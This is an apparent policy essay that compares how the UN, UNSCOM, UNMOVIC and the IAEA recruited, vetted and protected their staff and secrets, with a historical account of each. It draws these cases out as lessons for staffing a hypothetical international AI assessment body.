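Dag Hammarskjöld succeeded Lie in April 1953, while Americans who had lost their UN jobs were appealing to the organisation's Administrative Tribunal, an independent court for staff disputes. According to his November personnel report (United Nations, 1953), the tribunal decided 21 cases in August and found for the employee in 11. It awarded compensation in seven and ordered the UN to reinstate the other four people. Hammarskjöld refused to take them back, as the tribunal's statute allowed, and in October the tribunal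 awarded them compensation instead.

Dag Hammarskjöld, who became the best-known defender of an independent secretariat, refused early in his term to reinstate four people whose dismissals the tribunal had overturned. He may have thought that reinstating them would provoke Congress into cutting off funds, though he did not give that reason in his report.

He also asked the General Assembly for wider powers to dismiss permanent staff, so that he could remove people who lacked integrity, people whose past would have ruled them out if the UN had known about it, and anyone whose departure would serve the organisation's good administration. He proposed to ban all political activity except voting and anything else his own rules permitted.

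Hammarskjöld distinguished integrity from political loyalty. His example of someone without integrity was an official who took favours in return for influence. This gave the UN a standard of its own, which it could apply to staff of any nationality. But "good administration" was so vague that a Secretary-General under pressure could have used it to dismiss an official whom a government disliked, without mentioning loyalty. To limit this risk, Hammarskjöld proposed that a special board should consider each case first and that staff should still be able to appeal to the tribunal.

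Hammarskjöld took a firmer line on evidence. In his 1961 lecture he said that a Secretary-General who dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on a conclusion whose evidence the government would not show him, would in effect be taking instructions from that government, which Article 100 forbids. He said that the United States had recognised this principle in its procedures for hearings and for sending information to the UN. That recognition was incomplete, because the order still let American officials withhold whatever they thought security required.

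### The FBI and UN headquarters

FBI agents also approached UN staff about matters unrelated to the loyalty programme. In May 1953 Hammarskjöld drafted guidance on what staff could say, which survives with a letter from the UN legal department (United Nations 1953). He wrote that staff had no specific legal duty to answer an agent's questions but should generally help with proper ones. They should not disclose unpublished official business, discuss their own or a colleague's contacts with their home governments, or answer questions about political or religious views, but they should hand over evidence of a crime.

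His advisers worried about how this would look if it became public. If the FBI suspected an official of spying, it might legitimately ask about his contacts with a foreign government, and the UN would appear to be obstructing it. Staff could also misuse the guidance. One employee had already falsely told investigators that he had instructions not to say whether he had been to China.

The advisers suggested that Hammarskjöld postpone the letter or limit it to official business. Constantin Stavropoulos, who ran the legal department, passed on a third suggestion, which was to write a limited letter that could go to Lodge and another, marked "Personal and Confidential", containing the rest.

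In November the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained to a Senate subcommittee that his agents had no right to follow a suspect into the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and had similar difficulty watching people attached to UN headquarters (*Alleged Spy Dispute*). The country that hosted an AI body would probably face the same dispute, because its security service would want to watch the staff for foreign spies and other members would suspect it of spying on the body itself.

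### What the investigations found

The programme uncovered very few people with communist affiliations, according to the National Archives. By early November 1953 Hammarskjöld had received some information about American staff but no finding of reasonable doubt about anyone's loyalty. A decade later, an official told Congress that international organisations had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds.

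This could mean that the checks deterred communists from applying, or that there had never been many at the UN. But dismissals are a poor measure of the programme's effect, because most of it came at hiring. The same official said that in many instances organisations had rejected a candidate because of the loyalty information. Those candidates may never have known why they were rejected.

The United States began pressing the UN almost at once to clear Americans before hiring them. When the State Department sent Lie the order, it asked him to postpone further American appointments until the new system was fully working, and he avoided promising to. Hammarskjöld later clashed with Lodge over the same issue. One UN memo records that his reply to a letter from Lodge caused "some consternation" at the American mission, and that a UN official suggested both men withdraw their letters so that Lodge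 could write a milder one. But by 1963 the UN was waiting for the results of their loyalty investigations before it put Americans on the payroll.

The IMF and the World Health Organization (WHO) refused to let the FBI question their employees at work or see their files, but the FBI could still look for information elsewhere. The WHO also agreed to wait for a loyalty report before offering an American a job, and apparently had no such agreement with any other country.

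In 1975 the FBI concluded that Americans were not the main subversive problem at the UN. It was more worried about Soviet nationals, whom Executive Order 10422 did not cover.

### Soviet secondment and the "neutral man"

Most of Hammarskjöld's Oxford lecture answered the Soviet claim that nobody can be neutral. He argued that the claim confused two meanings of "neutral". If neutrality meant staying out of every political dispute, UN officials could not do their jobs. In July 1960 the Security Council had told him to give the Congo's government military assistance, in consultation with that government. The government then split into rival factions, each with supporters among the UN's members. Anything he did would offend somebody, and doing nothing would have meant abandoning the Council's decision.

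Neutrality in the other sense meant that national interests and ideologies should not affect how an official did the task. Hammarskjöld asked officials to know their own sympathies and keep them from influencing their actions, and pointed out that every judge has the same duty.

Hammarskjöld did not rely on self-control alone. An official could leave less to personal judgement by following the Charter, earlier decisions and recognised legal principles, and by reporting fully to the governments that had set the task. On the Congo, he also consulted a committee of the states most closely involved. An AI assessor could similarly apply thresholds that states had agreed beforehand, though she would still have to decide what a disputed test result meant.

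In the lecture, Hammarskjöld criticised governments that wanted to fill most UN posts with officials on loan. He said these governments saw an international official mainly as a representative of his country and its ideology. He did not name them, but the description fitted the Soviet Union, which filled its share of UN posts almost entirely with officials on fixed-term secondment.

Some UN staff were spies. In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, for buying American naval secrets. A federal court convicted both men of espionage, and the United States exchanged them the following year for imprisoned Soviet dissidents.

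The case shows how much Hammarskjöld's system depended on governments sending people of integrity, though it does not disprove what he said about such people. Enger and Chernyayev were caught by the government they were spying on, not by the UN.

Permanent contracts would have solved only part of the problem. They free an official from depending on a ministry at home, but they do much less to guard against an agent whom an intelligence service recruited before he applied for the job, and they cannot protect an official's relatives in Moscow.

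### Ozonoff v. Berzak

American courts eventually stopped the loyalty programme, more to protect free speech than to protect the UN's independence. David Ozonoff, a doctor and expert in international health, first encountered the programme in 1970, when he applied to spend six months writing a monograph for the WHO. The FBI ran a full investigation, and the State Department made inquiries abroad. Several months later the government concluded that it had no reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and he wrote the monograph.

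The WHO wanted to employ him again but would not proceed until he went through another check. He sued, arguing that the first investigation had invaded his privacy and damaged his reputation, and that the prospect of a second discouraged him from joining organisations or saying what he thought.

A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1984, in an opinion by Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court. *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (Breyer, 1984) held that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order let officials count "advocacy of revolution" against an applicant, a phrase that could cover peaceful arguments for sweeping constitutional change. The government replied that the finding was only advice, which the WHO could ignore. Breyer answered that nothing in the record suggested that international organisations routinely ignored such advice, so a sensible applicant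 would watch what he said.

The ruling applied only to people seeking work at the WHO. The lower court had also held that the President had no constitutional power to issue the order, but Breyer left that question undecided. He accepted that some jobs might justify stricter checks for security or foreign policy reasons, and stressed that Ozonoff was a doctor who wanted to fight disease. A check on an assessor who would read working attack methods would be much easier to defend in an American court, provided it covered spying, debts and foreign contacts and excluded political opinions.

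### Hinton v. Devine and the end of the programme

A delayed clearance could block a UN appointment, as it did for William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hired him as an adviser on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia, and he received loyalty clearances in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 the US government did not answer his request for clearance, and the FAO told him that it could not complete his appointment without a report. He returned to the project that year as an employee of the Chinese government.

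Hinton sued early in 1984. His clearance arrived on 5 April, eight days after a conference before the judge, but he continued with the case. On 8 April 1986 a federal district court in Pennsylvania struck down the whole order. Troutman (1986), in *Hinton v. Devine*, found that the order never defined "loyalty" or "derogatory information", which left investigators to decide what counted against a person. The judge also objected that officials could send damaging information to an employer before the applicant could answer it. Even if the applicant later won the hearing, the employer might already have chosen someone else.

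In its defence, the government described Americans at international organisations as "de facto" representatives of the United States. It also argued that an organisation that put a disloyal American on a team meant to balance its members' interests might wrongly think the team fairly represented American interests. This argument is close to the view of international staff that Hammarskjöld had attacked in Oxford. Troutman took the defence as a sign that the government wanted to keep out people whose politics it disliked.

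The court also barred the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of any American. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) cites a motion to drop the appeal, so the government seems to have accepted the ruling.

The order and the loyalty board's rules appear never to have been formally withdrawn. The Office of the Federal Register's text of the order has no note that a president has revoked it, and in May 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the board's rules, under the title *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board*. The National Archives describes the checks in the present tense, but its account is probably out of date, since it is hard to reconcile with the injunction.

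## Iraq: inspectors lent by governments, then inspectors employed by the UN

The American loyalty programme covered people the UN had chosen itself. In 1991 the UN needed weapons inspectors for Iraq within weeks, and it asked governments to choose, lend and pay them. They worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspections ended in 1998 amid accusations that it had helped American spies. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had the same job but hired nearly all its inspectors on UN contracts. This is the closest case to a before-and-after comparison of inspectors lent by governments and inspectors employed by the UN, although much else changed at the same time.

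### Why governments supplied the inspectors

Under the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 to find these weapons and supervise their destruction, and its inspectors began work in Iraq on 9 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme.

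Ewen Buchanan, who was a spokesman for UNSCOM and then for UNMOVIC, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that UNSCOM's work was meant to be over in six months. UNSCOM had no approved budget, and its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, often complained about how much time he spent raising money. Governments contributed cash, equipment and people. They paid the salaries of the professional staff they lent, while the UN paid secretaries and other support staff and gave each inspector about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

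Buchanan got his own job this way in 1995. UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for an official who was leaving. Buchanan had already left the diplomatic service, but a former colleague there offered him the post and said the Foreign Office would pay him.

The great advantage of relying on governments was speed. According to Buchanan, buying a photocopier through the UN could take six months, whereas a government might deliver computers the day after UNSCOM asked for them. UNSCOM could borrow people almost as easily, including specialists the UN did not employ, such as interpreters of aerial photographs.

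Borrowing also gave UNSCOM access to rare skills. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of its official history, notes that few people had ever made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and that they came from very few states. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) gives an example of what a trained inspector could notice. Iraq said that Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made a bacterial pesticide and animal feed. But a drier on the pesticide line could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and the right size to reach deep into people's lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had intended the factory for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

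Many governments turned down UNSCOM's requests because they had no suitable experts, or could not spare or afford them. As a result, Buchanan admitted, the teams' membership was skewed towards Western, English-speaking countries. China offered no experts until Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekéus in 1997. An AI body that depended on staff lent by governments would probably draw them from an equally narrow group of countries.

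### How governments chose a team

Ira Jacobs, who took part in UNSCOM inspections between 1995 and 1998 and led some of them, described how it put a team together in *UNSCOM* (Jacobs, 1999). Permanent staff in New York first set the aims of an inspection and listed the skills it needed. To inspect a large drug factory, for example, they wanted experts in plant design and drug formulation, translators, and someone who could search computer files quickly. UNSCOM sent the list to supporting countries' diplomatic missions in New York, which passed it to their foreign ministries. The ministries then found the people. UNSCOM rarely asked for anyone by name, except as chief or deputy chief inspector.

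As a chief inspector, Jacobs never pressed team members to say where they normally worked. Several, mostly technicians, translators or logistics staff, chose not to say. He found public concern about intelligence officers on the teams hard to reconcile with the fact that many of the necessary skills were found in intelligence agencies. In the process he described, the UN never checked who these people were.

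The UN gave the inspectors immunity for the length of their missions and told them not to take instructions from any government. Tucker, another former inspector, thought many of them were still influenced by their national interests, "if only unconsciously". But he found that most teams bonded quickly and came to identify strongly with the UN's goals.

An inspector committed to disarming Iraq could still tell colleagues at a defence laboratory back home what she had seen. Ekéus acknowledged that some information probably reached governments in this way, and Buchanan told the Yale-UN Oral History that such sharing was "impossible to police". An AI assessor who had studied a new attack method would likewise return home knowing it, even if she never copied a file.

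### The spying affair

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. After his defection, UNSCOM realised that Iraq had an organised system for hiding weapons and documents, run by the same security services that protected Saddam. If UNSCOM investigated how those services communicated and moved, it would learn things that could also help a foreign government bomb or overthrow him.

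On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspections to spy on the country. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) cited American and UN sources who said that American agents working under UN cover had eavesdropped on the units protecting Saddam Hussein and tracked his movements. The Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, suspected UNSCOM of helping American intelligence. Annan rejected this description of his views, which he said came from "so-called confidants", in *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (United Nations, 1999).

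According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages between Iraq's security services. The Americans reportedly gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the messages that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. US officials argued that UN resolutions called for such help, and that it was Iraq's own fault if the people hiding its weapons also guarded its leader. The newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

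American officials also admitted that spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams for three years but denied directing UNSCOM's intelligence work, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 6, 1999* (1999). TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), which drew on interviews with intelligence and military officials, reported that an operative from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team in March 1998. The officials insisted that they had never misused UNSCOM. A White House aide told the magazine that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq".

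Butler flatly denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone to spy (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). He may have meant that UNSCOM collected information only to find weapons. But under the arrangement that the US government confirmed, UNSCOM had no control over messages that the Americans intercepted and did not share with it.

In March the Washington Post made a more serious allegation, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996 UNSCOM had begun sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office by radio link. The Post reported that the American technicians who installed and ran the system hid antennas in it, which picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post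 also said that at least two other technicians lent by the American government to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

The US government never confirmed this second operation. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, and denied that it had used the intelligence to try to change Iraq's government. He would not discuss whether it had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge. Annan, Butler and Ekéus said they knew nothing of such an operation. It therefore remains a detailed allegation from unnamed officials, though Buchanan noted that no American official ever dismissed the newspaper reports as nonsense.

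The claims of Scott Ritter, a former American marine who resigned from UNSCOM in 1998, are harder to assess. In a book he was about to publish, Ritter wrote that the CIA had put covert operators on inspection teams, and that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during a coup attempt in June 1996. He suggested they might have organised the coup. The New York Times, which obtained proofs of the book, noted that he did not give evidence for all his claims.

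A national clearance would not have helped against either form of spying, because the spying state would have issued it. The UN could have caught such technicians only by asking who employed them or by taking the equipment apart.

The confirmed operation is perhaps a better guide to what an AI body should expect. UNSCOM had a legitimate use for the intercepts, but it let the state that supplied the technicians keep everything UNSCOM did not need. A test of an AI model would also produce information that the assessors did not need. They might have to record thousands of the model's actions to establish that it could carry out a cyberattack, and a rival company could use the recordings to learn how the model works. If governments had lent both the assessors and the computers, each government might keep a copy.

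### What the affair did to the inspectors

Iraq had called the inspectors spies since 1991. At one stage it banned Americans from the teams, and by January 1998 it was again objecting to who was on them. The U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) replied that the UN chose inspectors for their expertise and that Iraq could not choose among them. This was only partly true, because the UN usually specified the skills it needed and let governments select the inspectors.

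The inspections had already ended when the newspaper reports appeared. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998 and banned routine monitoring in October, and UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff in December, just before the bombing. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The news agency IPS wrote that Iraq now stood "vindicated". Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some officials and diplomats at the UN doubted that either the inspection system or Butler would last much longer. Butler, who already had critics on the Security Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term.

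Buchanan thought the affair was unfair to the thousands of people who had left comfortable jobs to do dangerous work in Iraq. They could not clear their names because the UN had not selected most of them or checked their backgrounds, and so could not vouch for them. Suspicion fell on them regardless of nationality or job, even if they had never met a spy.

That spring a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended to the Security Council that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the recommendation did not come from UNSCOM's opponents.

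### UNMOVIC's contracts

The Council went further in December 1999 and replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained. The new chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, and the United Nations (2000) published his organisational plan in April. Under the plan, the UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who would be subject to Article 100 of the Charter and to strict confidentiality rules. UNMOVIC could take government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. It would also keep a roster of specialists to add to its inspection teams. They had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining the roster and would receive UN contracts when called on.

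The change also left governments knowing less about the inspectorate's staff. In October 2002 a British member of parliament asked how many Britons worked for UNMOVIC and what their qualifications were. "As far as we are aware", replied Mike O'Brien, a Foreign Office minister, there were seven full-time staff, and another Briton was training potential inspectors on a short contract (Hansard, 2002). UNMOVIC did not have to tell the British government that it intended to hire a Briton, or disclose the person's qualifications.

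Seven years earlier, the Foreign Office had found Buchanan his job and paid him. By 2002 it was not entirely sure how many Britons UNMOVIC employed, so it is very unlikely to have cleared each of them for the work.

UNMOVIC reported that UNSCOM had found it harder than UNMOVIC did to convince governments that it could protect confidential information, because so many of UNSCOM's staff came from other governments. A state that gave UNSCOM a satellite photograph had to assume that several foreign ministries might hear about it.

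UNMOVIC also set up a single office to receive intelligence. Governments could give intelligence only to that office or to Blix himself, and UNMOVIC was not to pass any back. This one-way rule protected UNMOVIC from a repeat of the UNSCOM affair, but it probably meant that UNMOVIC received less information, because a service that hands over a tip usually wants to hear whether it was any good. UNMOVIC admitted that the policy may have discouraged some governments and that nobody could tell how much they had withheld.

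UNMOVIC still relied on governments for some technical help. It borrowed a very few specialists, including communications staff, and a member state helped provide its encryption. It accepted that countries with advanced code-breaking services might be able to read its messages, and concentrated on keeping Iraq out. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but the people the Post had accused were communications technicians. An AI body with career assessors would still have to check who maintained its servers.

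### What checks UNMOVIC made

Blix's plan repeated the Charter's standard for hiring staff. Neither the plan's staffing provisions nor UNMOVIC's later account of its recruitment mentions a background investigation. UNMOVIC may have checked its recruits without publishing the details, but these documents contain no evidence that it looked into their finances or foreign contacts, or asked their governments about them.

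It relied instead on limiting what each person could see. Staff received sensitive information, such as the location and time of an inspection, only if they needed it for their work. Guards controlled access to the inspectors' part of the Baghdad headquarters, offices had coded locks, and security staff occasionally swept them for listening devices. These precautions also protect against honest but careless employees, whom no background investigation would catch.

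The paperwork was less secure. UNMOVIC acknowledged that neither body had a good system for registering and storing its material, and that some documents were "lost, misplaced or stolen", but it did not say who was responsible for any thefts. Losing control of documents in this way would be much more serious for an AI body.

### Experts who go home

In its comparison, UNMOVIC found that many countries lent UNSCOM their very best people in the early years but later tended to offer less experienced ones. It gave no figures. The reason is probably that a defence laboratory can spare its best chemist for a six-month emergency but is less willing to do so in the seventh year of a job with no clear end.

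UNSCOM could not always get an inspector back for a second visit to a site either, and replacements spent much of their time learning about the facility and its Iraqi staff. UNSCOM kept a small core of experienced people and used its best inspectors repeatedly, but UNMOVIC thought the core should have been larger. Tucker agreed that people who had served on several inspections were particularly valuable, because the evidence at a factory often lay in small details that meant little to someone who did not know the history of Iraq's programmes.

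Staff losses worsened when inspections stopped. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained on government contracts could not transfer automatically to UNMOVIC and had to compete with outside candidates. In the end, UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced staff.

Secondment was only one reason. Inspectors with nothing to inspect might well have left a permanent agency too, though it could have paid a few to stay. Politics also contributed. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some members of the Security Council were pressing Blix not to take experienced arms control specialists, to placate Iraq, which most wanted to be rid of the people who knew most about its weapons.

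UNMOVIC tried to rebuild this knowledge through training. UNSCOM had given chief inspectors three days of training in Bahrain before a mission and left most others to learn on the job. UNMOVIC trained everyone for several weeks, including the people on its roster, who came from more than 50 countries. It believed this mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda, and that inspectors from countries without weapons programmes could sometimes correct their colleagues' judgements.

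UNMOVIC still struggled to find munitions specialists, missile engineers and interpreters who understood technical Iraqi Arabic. Experienced staff were so scarce that the division running inspections and the division analysing the results competed for the same people. The roster helped UNMOVIC find existing experts, but offering UN contracts could not increase their number.

UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate should hire a balanced group of qualified experts on fixed-term contracts. People on loan were cheap and might be excellent, but others would suspect that their first loyalty was to their own governments. UNMOVIC thought this suspicion was damaging enough by itself, and did not accuse UNSCOM's inspectors of disloyalty.

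These contracts were not career employment. Headquarters staff had fixed terms, which the chairman could decline to renew, and the people on the roster worked for the UN only when it needed them. Many presumably had jobs at home, perhaps in the same kind of defence laboratory that had lent staff to UNSCOM. The UN did select and train them, and it paid them while they were in Iraq, which was a real change. But when the contract ended, a roster inspector would be as free as a seconded one to tell her old colleagues what she had seen, and as dependent on her employer for promotion.

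### How far the comparison holds

UNMOVIC's preference for UN contracts is unsurprising, because it was comparing its own arrangements with those of the body it had replaced. The two bodies also differed in several other ways that could have affected their performance.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional staff** | Mostly on loan, paid by governments | Mostly UN employees |
| **Time from creation to first inspection** | About two months | Nearly three years |
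| **Money** | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets; a share of Iraq's oil sales from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil sales from the start |
| **Satellite images** | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| **Period of inspections** | Seven and a half years | Less than four months |

Some of UNMOVIC's improvements had little to do with who employed the staff. It had time to give everyone several weeks of training because Iraq did not let it in until November 2002. Seconded experts could have taken the same courses if their governments had released them for long enough. UNMOVIC could also buy its own satellite images because commercial ones had become far better since 1991.

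UNSCOM had to borrow staff at first because it could not pay them, but it went on borrowing its professional staff after it had the money. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds of Iraq's permitted oil sales, and Buchanan recalled that it came to take in much more than it spent. By then it may have preferred to avoid the UN's slow recruitment procedures, or have been used to the old system. An AI body that began with seconded experts as a temporary measure might also find it hard to stop using them.

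The political setting also differed. In late 2002 American forces were gathering in the Gulf, which gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate with any inspectors, whoever paid them. UNSCOM had strong support on the Security Council in its early years and lost it gradually as disputes with Iraq dragged on. UNMOVIC left Iraq after four months, which is too short a time to show that UN contracts would have protected its reputation from a similar decline, or that no intelligence service would have placed an agent on its roster.

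The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that employing inspectors directly let the inspectorate choose individuals, bring them back and train them to a common standard, and deprived Iraq of its easiest argument against them. There is no sign that these inspectors were less able than those on loan, although UNMOVIC had UNSCOM's archives and some of its best people. The comparison does not show that UN employees were harder for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

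Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it had not resolved all its questions about Iraq's past programmes. It later wrote that with more time it could have settled many of them. The United States would not wait, and the invasion began two days after the last inspection. UNMOVIC's staffing rules dealt mainly with Iraq's complaint that the inspectors served the United States, and could not make the United States accept the inspectors' timetable or doubts.

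## The International Atomic Energy Agency: career inspectors whom states can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to bombs. It employs its own inspectors, and any country can refuse individual inspectors. Most international inspections depend on the inspected state's consent, but the Security Council imposed UNMOVIC's inspections on Iraq, so Iraq could not refuse individual inspectors.

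### How an inspector gets into a country

The agency opened in 1957, but its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, did not decide where inspectors would come from until June 1961. Under the rule in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), every professional inspector is a member of the agency's staff. The Director General recommends candidates to the Board and appoints them once it approves, so governments see each name before the agency hires anyone.

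After the Board approves an inspector, she must still be designated for each country she will inspect, a procedure that lets the state accept or refuse her. The IAEA's model agreement for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, has governed designation since the early 1970s. The Director General sends the state her name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. He may designate only people the state has accepted, so a government can keep her out by not answering.

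A state can also object to an inspector after accepting her, even if she has inspected its plants for years. The agency must then withdraw her designation and propose someone else. The safeguards agreement does not require the state to give a reason.

A designated inspector may still need a visa. Before a routine inspection, the agency normally tells the state who is coming and which sites they will visit. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants holding plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week for most others. State officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not delay them.

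Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for a further agreement that gives the agency wider access, an inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects her within three months. The state can still have her removed later. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so the older, stricter rule applies there.

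If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". INFCIRC/153 does not define appropriate action or set a numerical limit on refusals.

This system lets states control who enters their nuclear plants without trusting one another's clearances. If the agency proposes a Brazilian inspector for Germany, the German government can search its own intelligence files, ask friendly services about her, and refuse her if it has doubts. The refusal applies only to Germany, so she can still work elsewhere. Rival states could accept this system more easily than NATO's.

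INFCIRC/153 requires a state's consent for inspectors who enter its territory but gives it no veto over the analysts in Vienna who read their reports. This is tolerable in nuclear inspections because much of the most important evidence is uranium and machinery that stays in the plant. An AI assessor might never visit the company whose model she assesses, so a state that wanted the same protection would have to approve everyone who could open the files.

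### What the agency knows about its own staff

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) quotes the agency's hiring standard, which closely follows the UN Charter's. Under the 1961 rules, the Director General sends the inspected state a written certificate of the inspector's qualifications.

Neither those rules nor INFCIRC/153 requires a background investigation by the agency or the inspector's home state. The staffing report does not mention one either, though it describes how the agency advertises posts and guards against conflicts of interest among its consultants. The agency appears not to conduct background investigations. It presumably checks degrees and references, as any large employer would, but it does not assure states that it has looked into an inspector's debts, relatives or foreign contacts. Each state has 30 days to find out what it can for itself.

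On 1 June 2025 the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff, many of whom work on matters other than inspection, such as medicine and nuclear power. The total included 69 French citizens, 39 Chinese, 29 Germans, seven Iranians and one Israeli. The staffing report omits the number of inspectors and the number of cost-free experts, the specialists whom governments lend to the agency at their own expense. In 2010, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, the safeguards department had around 730 staff, including some 245 full-time inspectors.

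Member states do pay for some other people at the agency. Between June 2023 and June 2025, they funded 57 junior professional officers. The agency also had 280 consultants, whom it hires for specific tasks and pays from its own regular budget.

The regular staff also hold fixed-term contracts, so "career" describes them only loosely. In June 2025, 83 of them were on their last contract. Like a seconded expert, an inspector nearing the end of her contract may hope for a job in a ministry at home. But her government does not pay her and cannot recall her during an investigation.

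### How the agency protects secrets

INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency from passing what it learns in a country to any other state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the job requires. If a state considers some design documents especially sensitive, it can keep them on its own premises, where inspectors must go to read them.

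The agency's Statute also forbids each employee to take instructions from outside the agency or disclose confidential information learned through their work. The Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a strict confidentiality regime, approved by the Board, that covers conditions of employment and procedures for dealing with breaches. Staff sign a confidentiality undertaking that still binds them after they leave.

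The penalties for leaking are much weaker than those a national official faces. The agency can at most dismiss a staff member who leaks, which is no threat to someone who has already left. A state could imprison the leaker only if its law covered the leak and immunity did not protect her.

The agency's confidential reports to governments often leak. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted one on the day the agency sent it to member states. Many diplomats had access to it, so the journalist did not need a source among the inspectors. An AI body that reported to a board of governments should expect its reports to leak too, and should leave the attack log out of them. Most board members would then have to accept the assessors' finding without seeing the evidence.

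### Weapon designs in Iraq and Libya

Most of what nuclear inspectors learn could embarrass a government or help a commercial competitor. A nuclear weapon design is far more dangerous and can be copied, so it is the closest parallel to hazardous AI evidence.

In September 1991, after the Gulf War, one of the agency's teams found documents in Baghdad about Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi officials kept them in a car park for four days. The agency's ordinary inspectors were trained to measure and account for nuclear material, and few could have judged whether a bomb design would work, so the agency turned to specialists from countries that had built nuclear weapons.

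The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it another reason to do so. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to seek or receive such help. Showing a workable weapon design to a Swedish or Egyptian inspector might not break the treaty, but it would spread the knowledge the treaty is meant to contain. A French weapons physicist would learn little that France did not already know.

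The Security Council applied the same reasoning to governments in December 2002, when Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The Council's five permanent members, also the five nuclear-weapon states, received the whole text. The ten elected members received a shorter version without the material that might help someone build a weapon. Syria, one of the ten, protested. Each of the fifteen members had one vote on what to do about Iraq, and the permanent five could also veto a decision.

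Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. It had bought drawings and instructions for a warhead from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The design was reportedly a Chinese one from the 1960s. The two governments wanted to remove the programme quickly, but verifying Libya's account of it was the agency's job. In January 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, agreed with American and British officials that the agency would verify the programme and the two governments would remove the equipment.

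They shared responsibility for the warhead documents in a similar way. Agency staff from nuclear-weapon states who had weapons experience examined the papers in Tripoli. The agency then sealed them, and an aircraft took them to the United States. The two parties did not entirely trust each other, and this compromise gave the Americans custody of the papers while the seal let the agency tell whether anyone had opened the package without it.

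Nationality decided who could do the most important part of the work, which fitted badly with the idea of an international staff whose members are interchangeable. A Japanese or Brazilian inspector was excluded from that work, however brilliant. ElBaradei, an Egyptian, had to report to the Board on documents that his nationality did not entitle him to read.

The agency also came to depend on national clearance, at least indirectly. Nobody works on warheads at an American, British or French weapons laboratory without a clearance, so for its most dangerous evidence the agency used people whom their own governments had once investigated. It did not require this of its other inspectors.

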